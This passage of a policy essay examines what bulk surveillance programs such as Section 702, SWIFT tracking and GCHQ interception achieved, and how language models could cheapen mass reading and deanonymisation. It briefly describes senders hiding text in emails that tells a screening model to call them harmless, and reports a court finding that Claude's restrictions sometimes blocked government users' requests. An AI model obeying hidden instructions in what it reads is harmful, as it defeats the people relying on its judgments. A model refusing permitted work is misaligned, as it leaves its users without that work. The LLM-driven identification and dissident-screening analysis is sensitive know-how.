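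Agencies can still find unknown suspects in bulk data, and Anderson's case of the extremist cell is good evidence that GCHQ has done so. But in this example, even half of the flagged people would be plotters only if the program wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent person in 100,000. A pattern that rare among innocent people usually has to be quite specific, such as an unusual way of using a particular app, and an agency is most likely to learn about it from a terrorist it has already caught.

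## What else the programs produced, and when it gave leverage

Hackers often leave patterns as specific as that. If malware connects to the same server from every computer it infects, a probe on a cable can flag each connection to that server, which ordinary users have almost no reason to contact. Encryption hides what the malware sends but usually not the server's address. This probably helps explain why GCHQ's boldest claim for bulk interception was about cyber-defence.

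The agency told Anderson that 95% of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the intelligence agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through metadata from bulk interception. Unlike most official figures, this is a claim about what the agencies would have missed without the program. But it covers only the attacks they detected. If hackers launched 1,000 attacks and the agencies detected 100, bulk interception would have found 95, or 9.5% of the total. It also doesn't show how many victims would have noticed the attack themselves a week later. Anderson agreed that bulk interception was crucial to cyber-defence, but he thought encryption might be slowly reducing its value in other fields.

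Detecting an attack helps only if someone can then stop it. According to PCLOB, the FBI once used Section 702 data to discover that China was trying to hack an American transportation facility, and it warned the people who ran the facility's network.

### What a share of reporting measures

American officials have published many figures for how much of their work uses Section 702. PCLOB's 2026 report collects these:

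| Output | Share that used Section 702 |
|---|---|
| NSA intelligence reports, 2024 and 2025 | 24% |
| Articles in the President's Daily Brief, 2024 | 59% |
| Articles in the President's Daily Brief, 2025 | 63% |
| FBI technical reporting on China, second half of fiscal 2025 | 53% |
| FBI technical reporting on Iran, second half of fiscal 2025 | 77% |
| CIA successes against the spread of advanced weapons | 70% |
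| CIA interdictions of synthetic drugs | 90% |

The comparable British figure is Anderson's finding that almost half of GCHQ's reporting in 2016 drew on data from bulk warrants.

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short intelligence articles for the President and a few senior officials. The 63% figure is the basis for the government's statement that more than 60% of the brief relies on the program. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), which the agencies published while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law, counts any article that "contained" Section 702 information reported by the NSA, so a single intercepted email is enough for an article to count. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, claimed much more when he said that "well over half of every item" came from Section 702, according to News From The States.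 If each counted article used ten pieces of information and one came from Section 702, the program would have supplied about 6% of the brief.

The gap between 24% of NSA reports and 63% of the President's articles is very weak evidence that his briefers find Section 702 unusually valuable, because drawing on several reports per article could produce the gap by itself. If each article drew on four NSA reports, chosen without regard to where the information came from, the chance that at least one used Section 702 would be 67% (1 − 0.76^4). With three reports it would be 56%. The number of NSA reports behind a typical article is not public.

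The share of reports that use a source shows how much analysts rely on it, but they may rely on it because it is fast and convenient. A newspaper might use one news agency in 60% of its foreign stories and lose very little by switching to a competitor. To measure the value of Section 702, we would need to know which articles analysts could not have written without it, and what the President would have decided differently without those articles. The government has published no such information. The figures do show that suddenly ending the program would disrupt a lot of work, and that its information regularly reaches the people who make the most important decisions.

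### From information to leverage

An article in the brief has an effect outside the government only if someone acts on it. A government can use knowledge to gain leverage, the ability to change what another party does, by bargaining from a stronger position, exposing or threatening to expose a secret, or identifying targets for police, soldiers and sanctions officials.

Before concluding that a hub gave a government leverage, we would want evidence that the data came from the hub rather than from a listening device or a hacked phone, that the government used the data, and that the other party then did something it would not otherwise have done. Most of the famous cases lack evidence for at least one of these.

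### Bargaining

Suppose a government would release up to five prisoners in exchange for a hostage, and the captors would accept two. Negotiators who don't know the captors' minimum might offer four. If they have read the captors' messages, they can hold out for two. But if the captors would refuse anything less than seven, the negotiators can learn from the messages only that no deal is possible.

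The American agencies say that Section 702 data gave diplomats "critical insights" before they negotiated over hostages in foreign countries, and helped return several hostages safely. This is the best public example of data from a hub helping in a negotiation, but the agencies don't name a hostage or a country, or explain what the diplomats did differently. The captors may have settled for less, or the diplomats may just have learned where the hostages were.

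In October 2003 the United States wanted the UN Security Council to give a mandate to peacekeeping and reconstruction in Iraq. A week before the vote the resolution seemed certain to fail, but it passed unanimously. In a staff newsletter leaked by Snowden and included in The Intercept's *The UN Security Council* (2018), the NSA attributed this partly to its reports on the Chinese, Russian, French, German and other delegations. The adviser on Iraq at the US mission to the UN told the NSA that its reports were "critical in shifting the balance, particularly with the Chinese and Russians", and had helped to isolate France and Germany.

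This is unusually direct evidence of leverage, because it comes from someone who used the intelligence and was not writing for the public. But it was a thank-you message in a staff newsletter, whose editors had little reason to print complaints. The same article praises the NSA's help with another Iraq resolution in November 2002, but leaves out a failure that came between the two resolutions. In January 2003 the NSA asked for extra surveillance of undecided members of the Council, including Chile and Angola, in a memo that the GCHQ translator Katharine Gun leaked to the press. The United States still could not get enough votes for a resolution clearing the way for the invasion, and it gave up in March. American diplomats may have known exactly what the undecided governments thought, but could not offer enough to change their minds.

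The NSA's *Silent Success* (2010) credits eleven branches of the agency with telling American diplomats how other Security Council members would vote on the June 2010 sanctions against Iran. It quotes the American mission as saying that the intercepts revealed other countries' red lines and gave the mission "an upper hand in negotiations". NDTV attributes the praise to Susan Rice, then the American ambassador to the UN.

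Twelve members voted for the sanctions, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the United States had three votes to spare. Brazil voted no even though the NSA had been collecting its communications since the start of the negotiations. The intercepts may have been more useful in private bargaining with Russia and China, which could have vetoed the resolution, but the document records no concession by either country.

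Neither document describes how the intelligence was collected. The messages from 2003 can't have come from PRISM, which didn't exist yet, and the Treasury isn't allowed to search SWIFT data for this purpose. In 2010 the targets were embassies and missions, which suggests bugs or hacking aimed at particular buildings. So these cases are decent evidence that reading diplomats' messages helps in a negotiation, but weak evidence that the four programs gave this advantage. Similarly, NSA's *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* mentions that both agencies supported policymakers through several rounds of nuclear talks with Iran, but not how they got the information or what it changed.

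Britain used mostly targeted methods to spy on the G20 meetings it hosted in London in 2009. According to NPR (2013), GCHQ set up internet cafes where it could intercept delegates' emails and record what they typed. It also broke into their BlackBerry phones. According to a document quoted in InDaily's *UK spies hacked foreign diplomats* (2013), this gave British ministers "advance copies of G20 briefings". GCHQ was particularly interested in the Turkish finance minister because British ministers wanted to know his country's attitude to financial reform. NSA analysts at a base in Yorkshire tried to decode the Russian president's calls to Moscow.

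GCHQ also ran a live display of delegates' phone calls, though it is unclear whether those records came from a hub. The display got faint praise in a thank-you note, as useful for seeing which delegations were active before, during and after the meeting. British ministers had the material in time to use it, but there is no public evidence that Turkey, Russia or anyone else accepted a different deal as a result.

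### Monitoring allied leaders

The Intercept (2014) reported that the NSA listed the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in a surveillance database with more than 100 other foreign leaders. Der Spiegel's *Embassy Espionage* describes evidence that the US had targeted her mobile phone from the roof of its Berlin embassy, a few minutes' walk from the parliament. A joint CIA and NSA unit ran this listening post, one of about 80 around the world. The post depended on having a building near its target rather than on access to a hub.

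But the NSA also reached Merkel's communications through a hub. From 2012 to 2014, Denmark's military intelligence service let the NSA tap cables from a base near Copenhagen. According to The Record's *NSA spied on European politicians through Danish telecommunications hub*, the NSA found the calls and messages of politicians across central and northern Europe using XKeyscore, the search tool that GCHQ analysts also used with Tempora.

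Nobody has shown what the United States did with those conversations. According to DW, Merkel did not know about the Danish operation before journalists revealed it in 2021. If so, any effect on her decisions almost certainly came from better-informed American diplomats, not from a threat. Monitoring her phone did not give Washington control of German policy. In March 2011, for example, Germany abstained from the Security Council vote to authorise force in Libya, which the United States supported.

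### Exposing secrets

In October 2012 the NSA circulated a document about six Muslim men it called "radicalizers" because it thought their speeches and videos encouraged extremism. The Huffington Post's *Top-Secret Document Reveals NSA Spied On Porn Habits* (2013) describes a proposal to damage the men's reputations by revealing behaviour that contradicted what they preached. The agency listed weaknesses for each man, such as "online promiscuity", careless use of facts or a glamorous lifestyle. It had sexually explicit information about at least two of them.

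The document did not accuse any of the six of planning an attack. Only about 1% of the contacts of the three who preached in English had ties to a militant or extremist group. So the NSA was considering whether to use people's private lives to weaken the influence of what they said, which is much closer to political control than stopping a bombing is. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, defended the idea as fairer and perhaps more humane than bombing someone.

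Some of the information came from FBI surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which could mean either Section 702 or individual court orders. There is no sign that the NSA carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether it would have worked.

PCLOB considers Section 702 a poor tool for repressing dissent in the United States, because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. This seems right about Americans, but it offers little reassurance to foreign critics of the United States. Only one of the six men was an American citizen or permanent resident.

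The FBI did carry out a similar plan against Martin Luther King. In November 1964 it sent him recordings from bugs in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Although the FBI had damaging material about a famous man and faced no serious oversight, King continued his campaign and helped lead the marches in Selma the following year. The FBI may have had more success with politicians, whom its director, J. Edgar Hoover, reportedly blackmailed with information about their affairs. But it gathered these secrets by surveilling particular people, long before anyone could search the world's email at a few companies.

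### Directing force, arrest and sanctions

The programs had their clearest effects when their intelligence showed someone with power where to use it. PCLOB reports that Section 702 helped find people involved in terrorist operations in the Middle East and Africa, and that American partners then arrested some of them and took military action against others. The targets included senior leaders. Section 702 collection also revealed that an al-Qaeda member had fraudulent travel documents, and this discovery contributed to his detention abroad. Section 702 helped other governments seize large quantities of fentanyl as well.

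In all of these cases, someone acted on data from American hubs, and the targets were detained, had drugs seized or were possibly killed. The main doubt is again how much the data contributed, since the published summaries leave out the role of other sources.

The power these programs gave also depended on having the means to act on the intelligence. An intercepted email could show a partner's air force where to find a militant, but someone still needed aircraft and the willingness to use them. An organisation with the same email but no police or soldiers to call on could have done much less with it.

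Officials can use payment records to direct sanctions in the same way. Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official, has said that the Treasury used records of suspicious transactions to work out where suspects lived and how they were connected. According to Boston University, he thinks financial intelligence showed the government where terrorist groups "had vulnerabilities". If officials learn that a militant group depends on one charity's bank account, they can freeze that account. The panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect work best together in such cases, because the first identifies a target for the second.

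### How much power this amounts to

Farrell and Newman argue that hub surveillance is a major instrument of state power, which helps a government counter its adversaries, bargain with them and shape how others see a dispute. They compare SWIFT data to a Rosetta stone for American counter-terrorism. Zarate (2018) told Congress that using financial power against America's enemies had provided "a form of asymmetric power" that relied heavily on private companies' decisions.

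People who saw the results evidently valued them. When European politicians challenged the SWIFT program, the American government sent its Secretary of State and Treasury Secretary to defend it, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the program was useless. But this is better evidence that the program produced useful intelligence than that it gave the United States leverage. Zarate was also talking about financial measures in general, including sanctions that would hurt a bank whether or not anyone had read its messages. And the United States could not prevent the European Parliament's first vote against the program in 2010, whatever it knew about European politicians at the time.

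The documented cases also give a more modest picture:

| Case | Source of the data | Did anyone use them? | Known effect on the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage talks | Hub | Yes | Contributed to releases, according to the agencies |
| Iraq resolution, 2003 | Unknown | Yes | Helped to shift votes, according to an American adviser |
| Iran sanctions, 2010 | Probably targeted | Yes | Unclear |
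| London G20, 2009 | Mostly targeted | Probably | None known |
| Merkel's phone, from Berlin | Targeted | Unknown | None known |
| Danish cables, 2012–2014 | Hub | Unknown | None known |
| "Radicalizers", 2012 | Unclear | Unknown | None known |
| Martin Luther King, 1964 | Targeted | Yes | He carried on |
| Plotters in the Middle East and Africa | Hub | Yes | Arrests and military action |

In the two cases where data from a hub is known, or officially claimed, to have made a difference, the other parties were hostage-takers or militants. There is no public case in which a government made a major concession because of what another government had learned at a hub. Most cases of coercion probably would not become public, though, so my reading of this table may be too confident.

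### Using a secret without losing its source

Using a secret can reveal where it came from. If police raid a warehouse the day after a smuggler mentions it in an email, he may conclude that they are reading his email, and he and everyone he knows may switch to another way of communicating. So a government should use a secret only if the gain from using it, *G*, is greater than *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that the government loses its source by using the secret and *V* is the value of what the source would otherwise have produced later.

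For example, if a source is worth 10 units a year and would last another five years, *V* is 50. If using the secret carries a 20% chance of losing the source, a government should use it only for a gain of more than 10. At a hub, *V* can be far larger because the same access covers thousands of targets. If *V* were 1,000, the gain would have to be more than 20 even with only a 2% chance of losing the access.

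This makes some uses much more attractive than others. A diplomat who knows that another country is bluffing can refuse to give way without revealing what he knows, since he might have refused anyway. A blackmailer has to tell his victim at least part of what he knows. She may not work out how he learned it, but she will start looking for the leak, and she may go to the police or publish the secret herself.

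Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by inventing another source. In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. British codebreakers read his telegram because it travelled over a cable that passed through Britain. They could not show it to the Americans without revealing that Britain was tapping a line American diplomats used, so British agents obtained a second copy from a telegraph office in Mexico City. The telegram's publication helped turn American opinion towards war, although German submarine attacks were already doing so. This is probably the best historical example of a secret from a hub changing what a powerful country did, and it worked by persuading that country rather than threatening it.

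Police do something similar when they use a SWIFT lead to find other evidence for a trial. Hubs also have an advantage over bugs and hacked phones, because people find it hard to stop using them. The Treasury's program kept producing thousands of leads after it became public in 2006. A terrorist group could avoid banks, but many of its members and donors would find that inconvenient. So *p* may be lower at a hub than the smuggler's example suggests, particularly once everyone knows about the collection.

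Defenders of these programs can also reasonably argue that the table may miss cases of leverage because they were kept secret. If a diplomat gets a slightly better deal because she has read the other side's instructions, neither she nor her government has any reason to say so, and the other side may never know. The American adviser who praised the NSA in 2003 said it didn't get public praise "for obvious reasons". A politician who gives in to blackmail has even more reason to keep quiet.

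This reply better explains why we lack evidence of quiet advantages in negotiation than why we lack evidence of regular blackmail. The many internal documents Snowden leaked included thank-you notes from diplomats and a proposal to discredit six preachers. If agencies were regularly coercing foreign officials, we might expect to find at least one completed case in the documents. If the chance of that was 50%, finding none should halve the odds we give to regular blackmail. It should not reduce them to zero, because other agencies might run such operations and keep the records away from NSA contractors.

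### What exposure cost

The 2013 leaks made surveillance public all at once, and the first diplomatic reactions were strong. Turkey, South Africa and Russia demanded explanations for the G20 operation, and Turkey rebuked a British diplomat and called spying on a NATO ally "scandalous". The story caused little trouble in Britain, according to The Irish Times' *Demands for UK to explain G20 bugging*, because politicians of all parties saw spying as a normal part of what intelligence agencies do.

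That June, Susan Rice played down the damage (The Christian Science Monitor, *Susan Rice says Snowden leaks have no significant diplomatic consequences*), but her assessment soon looked premature. In September Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington after reports that the NSA had monitored her communications. In October Merkel complained to President Obama by phone, and her foreign minister summoned the American ambassador. Members of her party questioned a planned EU-US trade agreement, and her office warned that Germany might seek to suspend the talks. But the next round went ahead in November, and Germany remained a close American ally.

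The Danish affair followed much the same course in public. When journalists revealed it in 2021, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the spying "unacceptable between allies" at a press conference with Merkel, as Courthouse News reported. More importantly, Danish officials had secretly ended the operation in 2014 after learning that the NSA had also spied on members of their own government, according to The Record. The NSA apparently lost access to a useful hub because it had used that access to spy on the government that provided it.

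American companies lost some business too. In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing for a fighter jet order worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told reporters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances, though the government publicly cited the price and Saab's willingness to share technology. In June 2014 Germany's interior ministry announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, partly because of concerns about surveillance. There were certainly other cases, but the total loss is hard to estimate because customers usually have several reasons for choosing a supplier.

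The legal consequences have lasted longer. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which thousands of companies used to transfer Europeans' data to America. In July 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, largely because American law put too few limits on surveillance programs such as those under Section 702 and gave Europeans no effective remedy.

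Neither ruling stopped the flow of data, because companies could switch to standard contracts that the court allowed under certain conditions. But in May 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under those contracts. Two months later the EU approved a third arrangement, after the United States had promised tighter limits on surveillance and created a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. The NSA kept its power to demand the data throughout, and the companies paid the legal fees and the fine.

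## Why agencies collected more than they could analyse, and what language models change

The NSA kept its power to demand data after 2013, but some of the documents Snowden leaked suggest that it was already collecting more than it could read and understand.

To analyse an intercepted phone call, someone may have to transcribe it, translate it, decide whether it deserves a closer look, work out who is speaking, judge what they mean and decide whether anyone else needs to know. The slowest step limits how many calls an agency can get through. If it can translate 10,000 calls a day but has enough analysts to assess only 500, hiring more translators only adds to the calls waiting for an analyst.

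### The fall in SWIFT searches in 2020

The pandemic showed how much the SWIFT program depended on people. According to the European Commission's 2022 review, the Treasury ran 54% fewer searches in 2020, when staff had to work from home, than in 2019, and 33% fewer than in 2021. If these percentages compare whole years, analysts ran about 13,900 searches in 2019, 6,400 in 2020 and 9,500 in 2021. The Treasury kept the data in a secure facility, so analysts at home probably could not search them. Meanwhile, the volume of messages SWIFT handed over rose slightly across the three years.

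Searches may have fallen partly because the Treasury sent no requests for new data in April, May and July 2020, which left analysts with fewer recent payments to look for. But three months is only about 5% of the five years of messages the Treasury can keep, which seems far too little to halve the number of searches. The pandemic may also have reduced demand, since suspects were travelling less and police were busy with other things.

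The fall in searches is still fairly good evidence that staff rather than data limited how much the Treasury used the program. We can't tell what the searches that weren't run would have found, because analysts with less time may have dropped the least promising ones first, and the Treasury does not publish results by year.

Analysts could not have made up for this by running broader searches. The Treasury told the EU's reviewers that broader searches make the system less effective because they return too much irrelevant data to be useful.

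### The leaked documents on overload

British agencies had a similar problem even with people they already suspected. A program called PRESTON intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people and organisations named on warrants. The Intercept (2016) published a secret 2009 study that found PRESTON had intercepted more than five million communications in six months and that nobody had viewed 97% of them. Staff had viewed about 150,000, roughly 800 a day. A minister had approved each target, so bulk interception can't explain this backlog.

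In February 2010, officials warned in a draft report that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence it already had. A second report the following month attributed the problem to a lack of staff and tools. Outside the highest-priority investigations, investigators received raw, unfiltered data and often had no time to assess it properly. The February report was a briefing for the Cabinet Office and the finance ministry, so MI5 had some reason to emphasise its shortages. The PRESTON study is stronger evidence because it counted what staff had viewed.

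The Intercept (2015) had earlier published about a dozen NSA documents on the same theme, many of them columns by analysts for their colleagues. One analyst warned of "analysis paralysis". Another reported a running joke that the only way to find out which phone-metadata collection mattered most was to shut something off and see if anyone screamed. He had tried to find out himself, in case the agency ran out of storage, and had given up.

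A deputy director said in 2011 that the NSA's system held two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of data at any given time and would be receiving a terabyte every second by the end of the year. At that rate, two petabytes would arrive every 33 minutes. The intelligence agencies' budget request for 2013 included $48.6 million for projects on "Coping with Information Overload".

According to a GCHQ slideshow, an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but 300 leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". If she can check only three leads and picks them at random, she would find the one interesting lead in the first set but an average of only 0.1 in the second, even though the second contains ten times as many.

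These documents show that overload worried people inside the agencies, but not how many threats the agencies missed because of it. According to some of the NSA documents, the agency was adjusting well. The Intercept also raises the case of Lee Rigby, a soldier murdered in London in 2013 by two men well known to MI5. Overload may have contributed to MI5 missing one man's calls to a radical in Yemen. The same man had also written online about wanting to kill a soldier. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in 2014 that this message was on a foreign company's system and that the agencies learned of it only after the attack, so it is a poor example of overload.

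Collecting more than anyone reads can also be a sensible policy. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software could let American agencies fully replace bulk collection with targeted collection, although better software could improve targeting and control how analysts used the data. According to Space Daily's *Report says no technological replacement exists for bulk data collection* (2015), the council thought a key part of bulk collection's value was its record of past communications, which might matter to a later investigation. A large unread store may therefore be working as intended, but this is a weaker excuse for PRESTON, where the unread messages belonged to people under investigation at the time.

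### What language models can do at each step

American intelligence agencies are adopting AI quickly. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to speed this up. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency can't wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's own journal, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they don't change how they work.

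These statements are good evidence of what the agencies want but much weaker evidence of what models have achieved, because no agency has published how many intercepted messages its models process or how accurately they do it. Most of what we can say about each step therefore comes from how models perform elsewhere.

Computers could already transcribe and translate a lot before agencies began using today's language models. In 2022 OpenAI released a free model that transcribes speech in almost 100 languages, and Meta released one that translates between 200. Newer models are better at slang and at using the rest of a conversation to interpret an unclear phrase. They are still likely to struggle with a bad phone line or a dialect that few people write down. An agency could probably clear a backlog of Russian emails with these models, but it would still need some human linguists for a backlog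 of calls in a rare dialect.

Models may help most with triage, or deciding which messages deserve a closer look. Older software looks for selectors, keywords or fixed patterns. A model can follow an instruction to find people trying to buy missile parts without a licence, even if they never use any of those words. It doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a model sorts the 300 leads in GCHQ's example and half of those it puts at the top are interesting. An analyst with time for three would then expect to find 1.5 interesting leads instead of 0.1. But if nobody looks at the leads near the bottom, the agency may never learn what the model missed.

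Public evidence is much better on linking identities, which means working out that two accounts belong to the same person or who owns an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised what each person had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of its guesses were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours.

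They also built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45% of the matches. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%. The system's performance declined gradually as the number of accounts grew. With 90% of its guesses correct, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project that it would still find about 27% among 100 million, though that is far more accounts than they tested.

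The people in these experiments were probably easier to identify than a careful smuggler would be, since they had publicly linked their accounts and many wrote a lot. The amount of writing matters. When the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles each and tried to match them, they correctly matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who sends two short emails a month may write too little to be identified. But the ability to match accounts by their content could have helped GCHQ with the extremists who kept changing how they communicated, provided that it could read what they wrote.

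Intelligence agencies would often be looking for a few people among a great many who don't match. The researchers estimate that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions of their system would find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of guesses correct. This estimate is much less secure than the others. It requires fewer than about one false match per million profiles without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such profiles. If the real rate of false matches were one in 5,000, a test of that size would still have a 37% chance of showing none, but only about 4% of the system's guesses would be correct.

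Understanding a message often requires facts that are not in it. Najibullah Zazi told the al-Qaeda courier that a marriage was ready, code for his planned subway bombing. Millions of people write about weddings, and his message was alarming only because of who received it and what he had asked for before. A model that knew this could probably work out the code, and could check far more conversations for similar phrases than any team of analysts could. Without this context, neither a model nor a very good analyst would have much reason to suspect him.

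The final step is deciding what matters, which depends on what a government is trying to do. *AI and expertise*, also published in the CIA's journal and written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate because they can't watch the world and make sense of it themselves. A model can draft a summary for a trade minister, but to choose what goes in it, the model needs information about what she already knows, what she has to decide this week and which mistakes would do serious harm. An agency could supply much of this information, so the obstacle is not permanent. But somebody has to answer for the choice, and a minister who acts on a wrong report will want to know who judged it reliable.

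### What it costs to read a million messages

Suppose an agency wants to read a million emails and pick out any that concern arms smuggling. Models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Assume that each email is 500 tokens long, including the instructions, and that the model charges $1 per million tokens. Also assume that an analyst needs 30 seconds per email and costs $60 an hour, including overheads:

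| | Model | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 500 million tokens | 8,333 hours |
| Price | $1 per million tokens | $60 an hour |
| Total cost | $500 | $500,000 |

These prices are round-number assumptions. A very capable model could cost 20 times as much, and running one on a classified network would add to the cost. But even at $10,000, the model would cost one-fiftieth as much as the analysts. It could also finish within hours if the agency had enough computers, while five analysts would need most of a year.

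Now suppose the model flags 1% of the emails and an analyst spends ten minutes checking each of those 10,000. Checking takes 1,667 hours and costs $100,000, or 200 times as much as the reading did at the lower price. The agency's total bill has still fallen from about $600,000 to about $100,500, but a free model would save it only another $500. The agency can now save much more by making the checks faster or the flags more accurate than by using a cheaper model.

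Models can do some of the checking too. If the experiments by Lermen and colleagues are a guide, an agent could try to identify all 10,000 senders for between $10,000 and $40,000. At that price, the $48.6 million in the 2013 budget request would pay for between 12 million and 49 million attempts. An agent could also look up whether a sender's company exists and has an export licence, but it could not visit the warehouse or persuade an employee to talk.

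Using language models to read collected material would therefore greatly loosen this limit on intelligence agencies without removing it. The Intercept reports that more than a decade ago, an NSA columnist disagreed with colleagues who said new technology would relieve the overload. He replied that more computing power had often increased the demands on analysts instead of reducing the flow of information. Language models might break this pattern because they can do some of the work of understanding the material as well as searching it. But if agencies respond by collecting and flagging ten times as much, analysts could be as busy as before.

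The law can also prevent an agency from using this capacity. Even if a few thousand dollars a day would pay for a model to read every SWIFT message the Treasury holds, the agreement with the EU forbids data mining and automated profiling.

### Mass surveillance and mass spying

In a December 2023 essay, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier distinguished between surveillance and spying. A detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one who spies on her reports what she said. The internet made surveillance of whole populations practical, because computers are good at sorting locations, purchases and call records. Spying on whole populations remained impractical because a person had to listen to or read the conversations. Schneier argued that AI would change this, since a model can summarise millions of conversations and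 answer questions about them.

The Intelligence and Security Committee found that bulk interception was valuable mainly for metadata. This may be because metadata is more useful than content for finding suspects. But GCHQ could process metadata automatically and needed people to read content, so it may have got little from the content because it couldn't read much of it. We can't tell from the committee's finding which explanation is right. If the main reason was a lack of readers, language models could make the content much more valuable.

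Because of encryption, Schneier's argument applies less to cables than to companies that store their users' messages in readable form. These include AI companies, whose users type questions directly into the model.

False alarms are a serious objection when the people an agency wants are very rare, as in the earlier example of 500 plotters among 50 million adults, but a much weaker one when the behaviour is common. Suppose 20% of a country's people criticise the government in private, and a model correctly classifies 95% of critics and 95% of non-critics. About 83% of the people it flags would be critics. A model that is poor at finding terrorists could therefore still be very effective at finding dissidents.

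A repressive government may also care less about mistakes. A democratic police force has to explain itself when it detains an innocent traveller, as GCHQ's errors in target discovery show, but a government that wants its critics to keep quiet might benefit from some uncertainty about who is on the list.

Deception is a more general problem. People who expect a model to read their messages can avoid suspicious topics, use private codes or send decoys. A model can write a million fake emails for little more than it costs to read them. Senders can also hide text in an email that tells the model to classify the email as harmless. Agencies can test for hidden instructions and compare what people write with what they do, such as whom they pay. Still, deception would probably work best for trained spies and organised smugglers, and worst for ordinary people who don't know that anyone is watching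 them.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the models find. Snowden pointed out in 2015 that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had already been under surveillance. The agencies already had their names, so another list of suspects might not have helped. Following one person around the clock takes a team of officers, however easily a model found him.

This limit depends on what the government wants to do. Arresting 100,000 people takes a large police force, but refusing them visas, freezing their bank accounts or blocking their applications for government jobs could take little more than adding their names to a database. Language models would add most to a government's power where acting against people is as easy to automate as reading their messages.

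### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 these questions became part of a dispute between the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's contracts barred the Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

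Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained the refusal by pointing to AI's analytic capacity. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but he argued that powerful AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. He said the law allowed this only because it had not caught up with the technology.

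This argument is plausible, and the experiments on linking identities support part of it. It also explains why the words "any lawful use" mattered so much. If buying the records and analysing them are both legal, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the kind of surveillance Amodei worried about.

But his objection was fairly narrow. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and said that national security agencies already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. He did not object in his statement to using it to read the messages of foreigners targeted under Section 702.

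The Department's case was mostly about who should decide how the military uses a model, and less about what models add to surveillance. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two of the problems the court identified. Restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation overseas. Amodei had said that, to his knowledge, the contract's two exceptions, for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Both accounts could be true if the blocked tasks fell outside those exceptions.

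The Department's threats suggest that it valued the technology. Amodei wrote that it had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and also to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential. But the Department used Claude for planning, simulation and cyber operations as well as intelligence, so the threats are weak evidence of how much it expected to gain from surveillance.

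President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have since disagreed about why the Department acted. In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic and found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) for speech that the Constitution protects (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

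But on September 25, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found that Claude was excluded because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It left the President and the Secretary to weigh the competing risks. The court did not decide whether it would be legal to use AI to assemble Americans' data on a large scale, and the Department can look for other companies that accept its terms.

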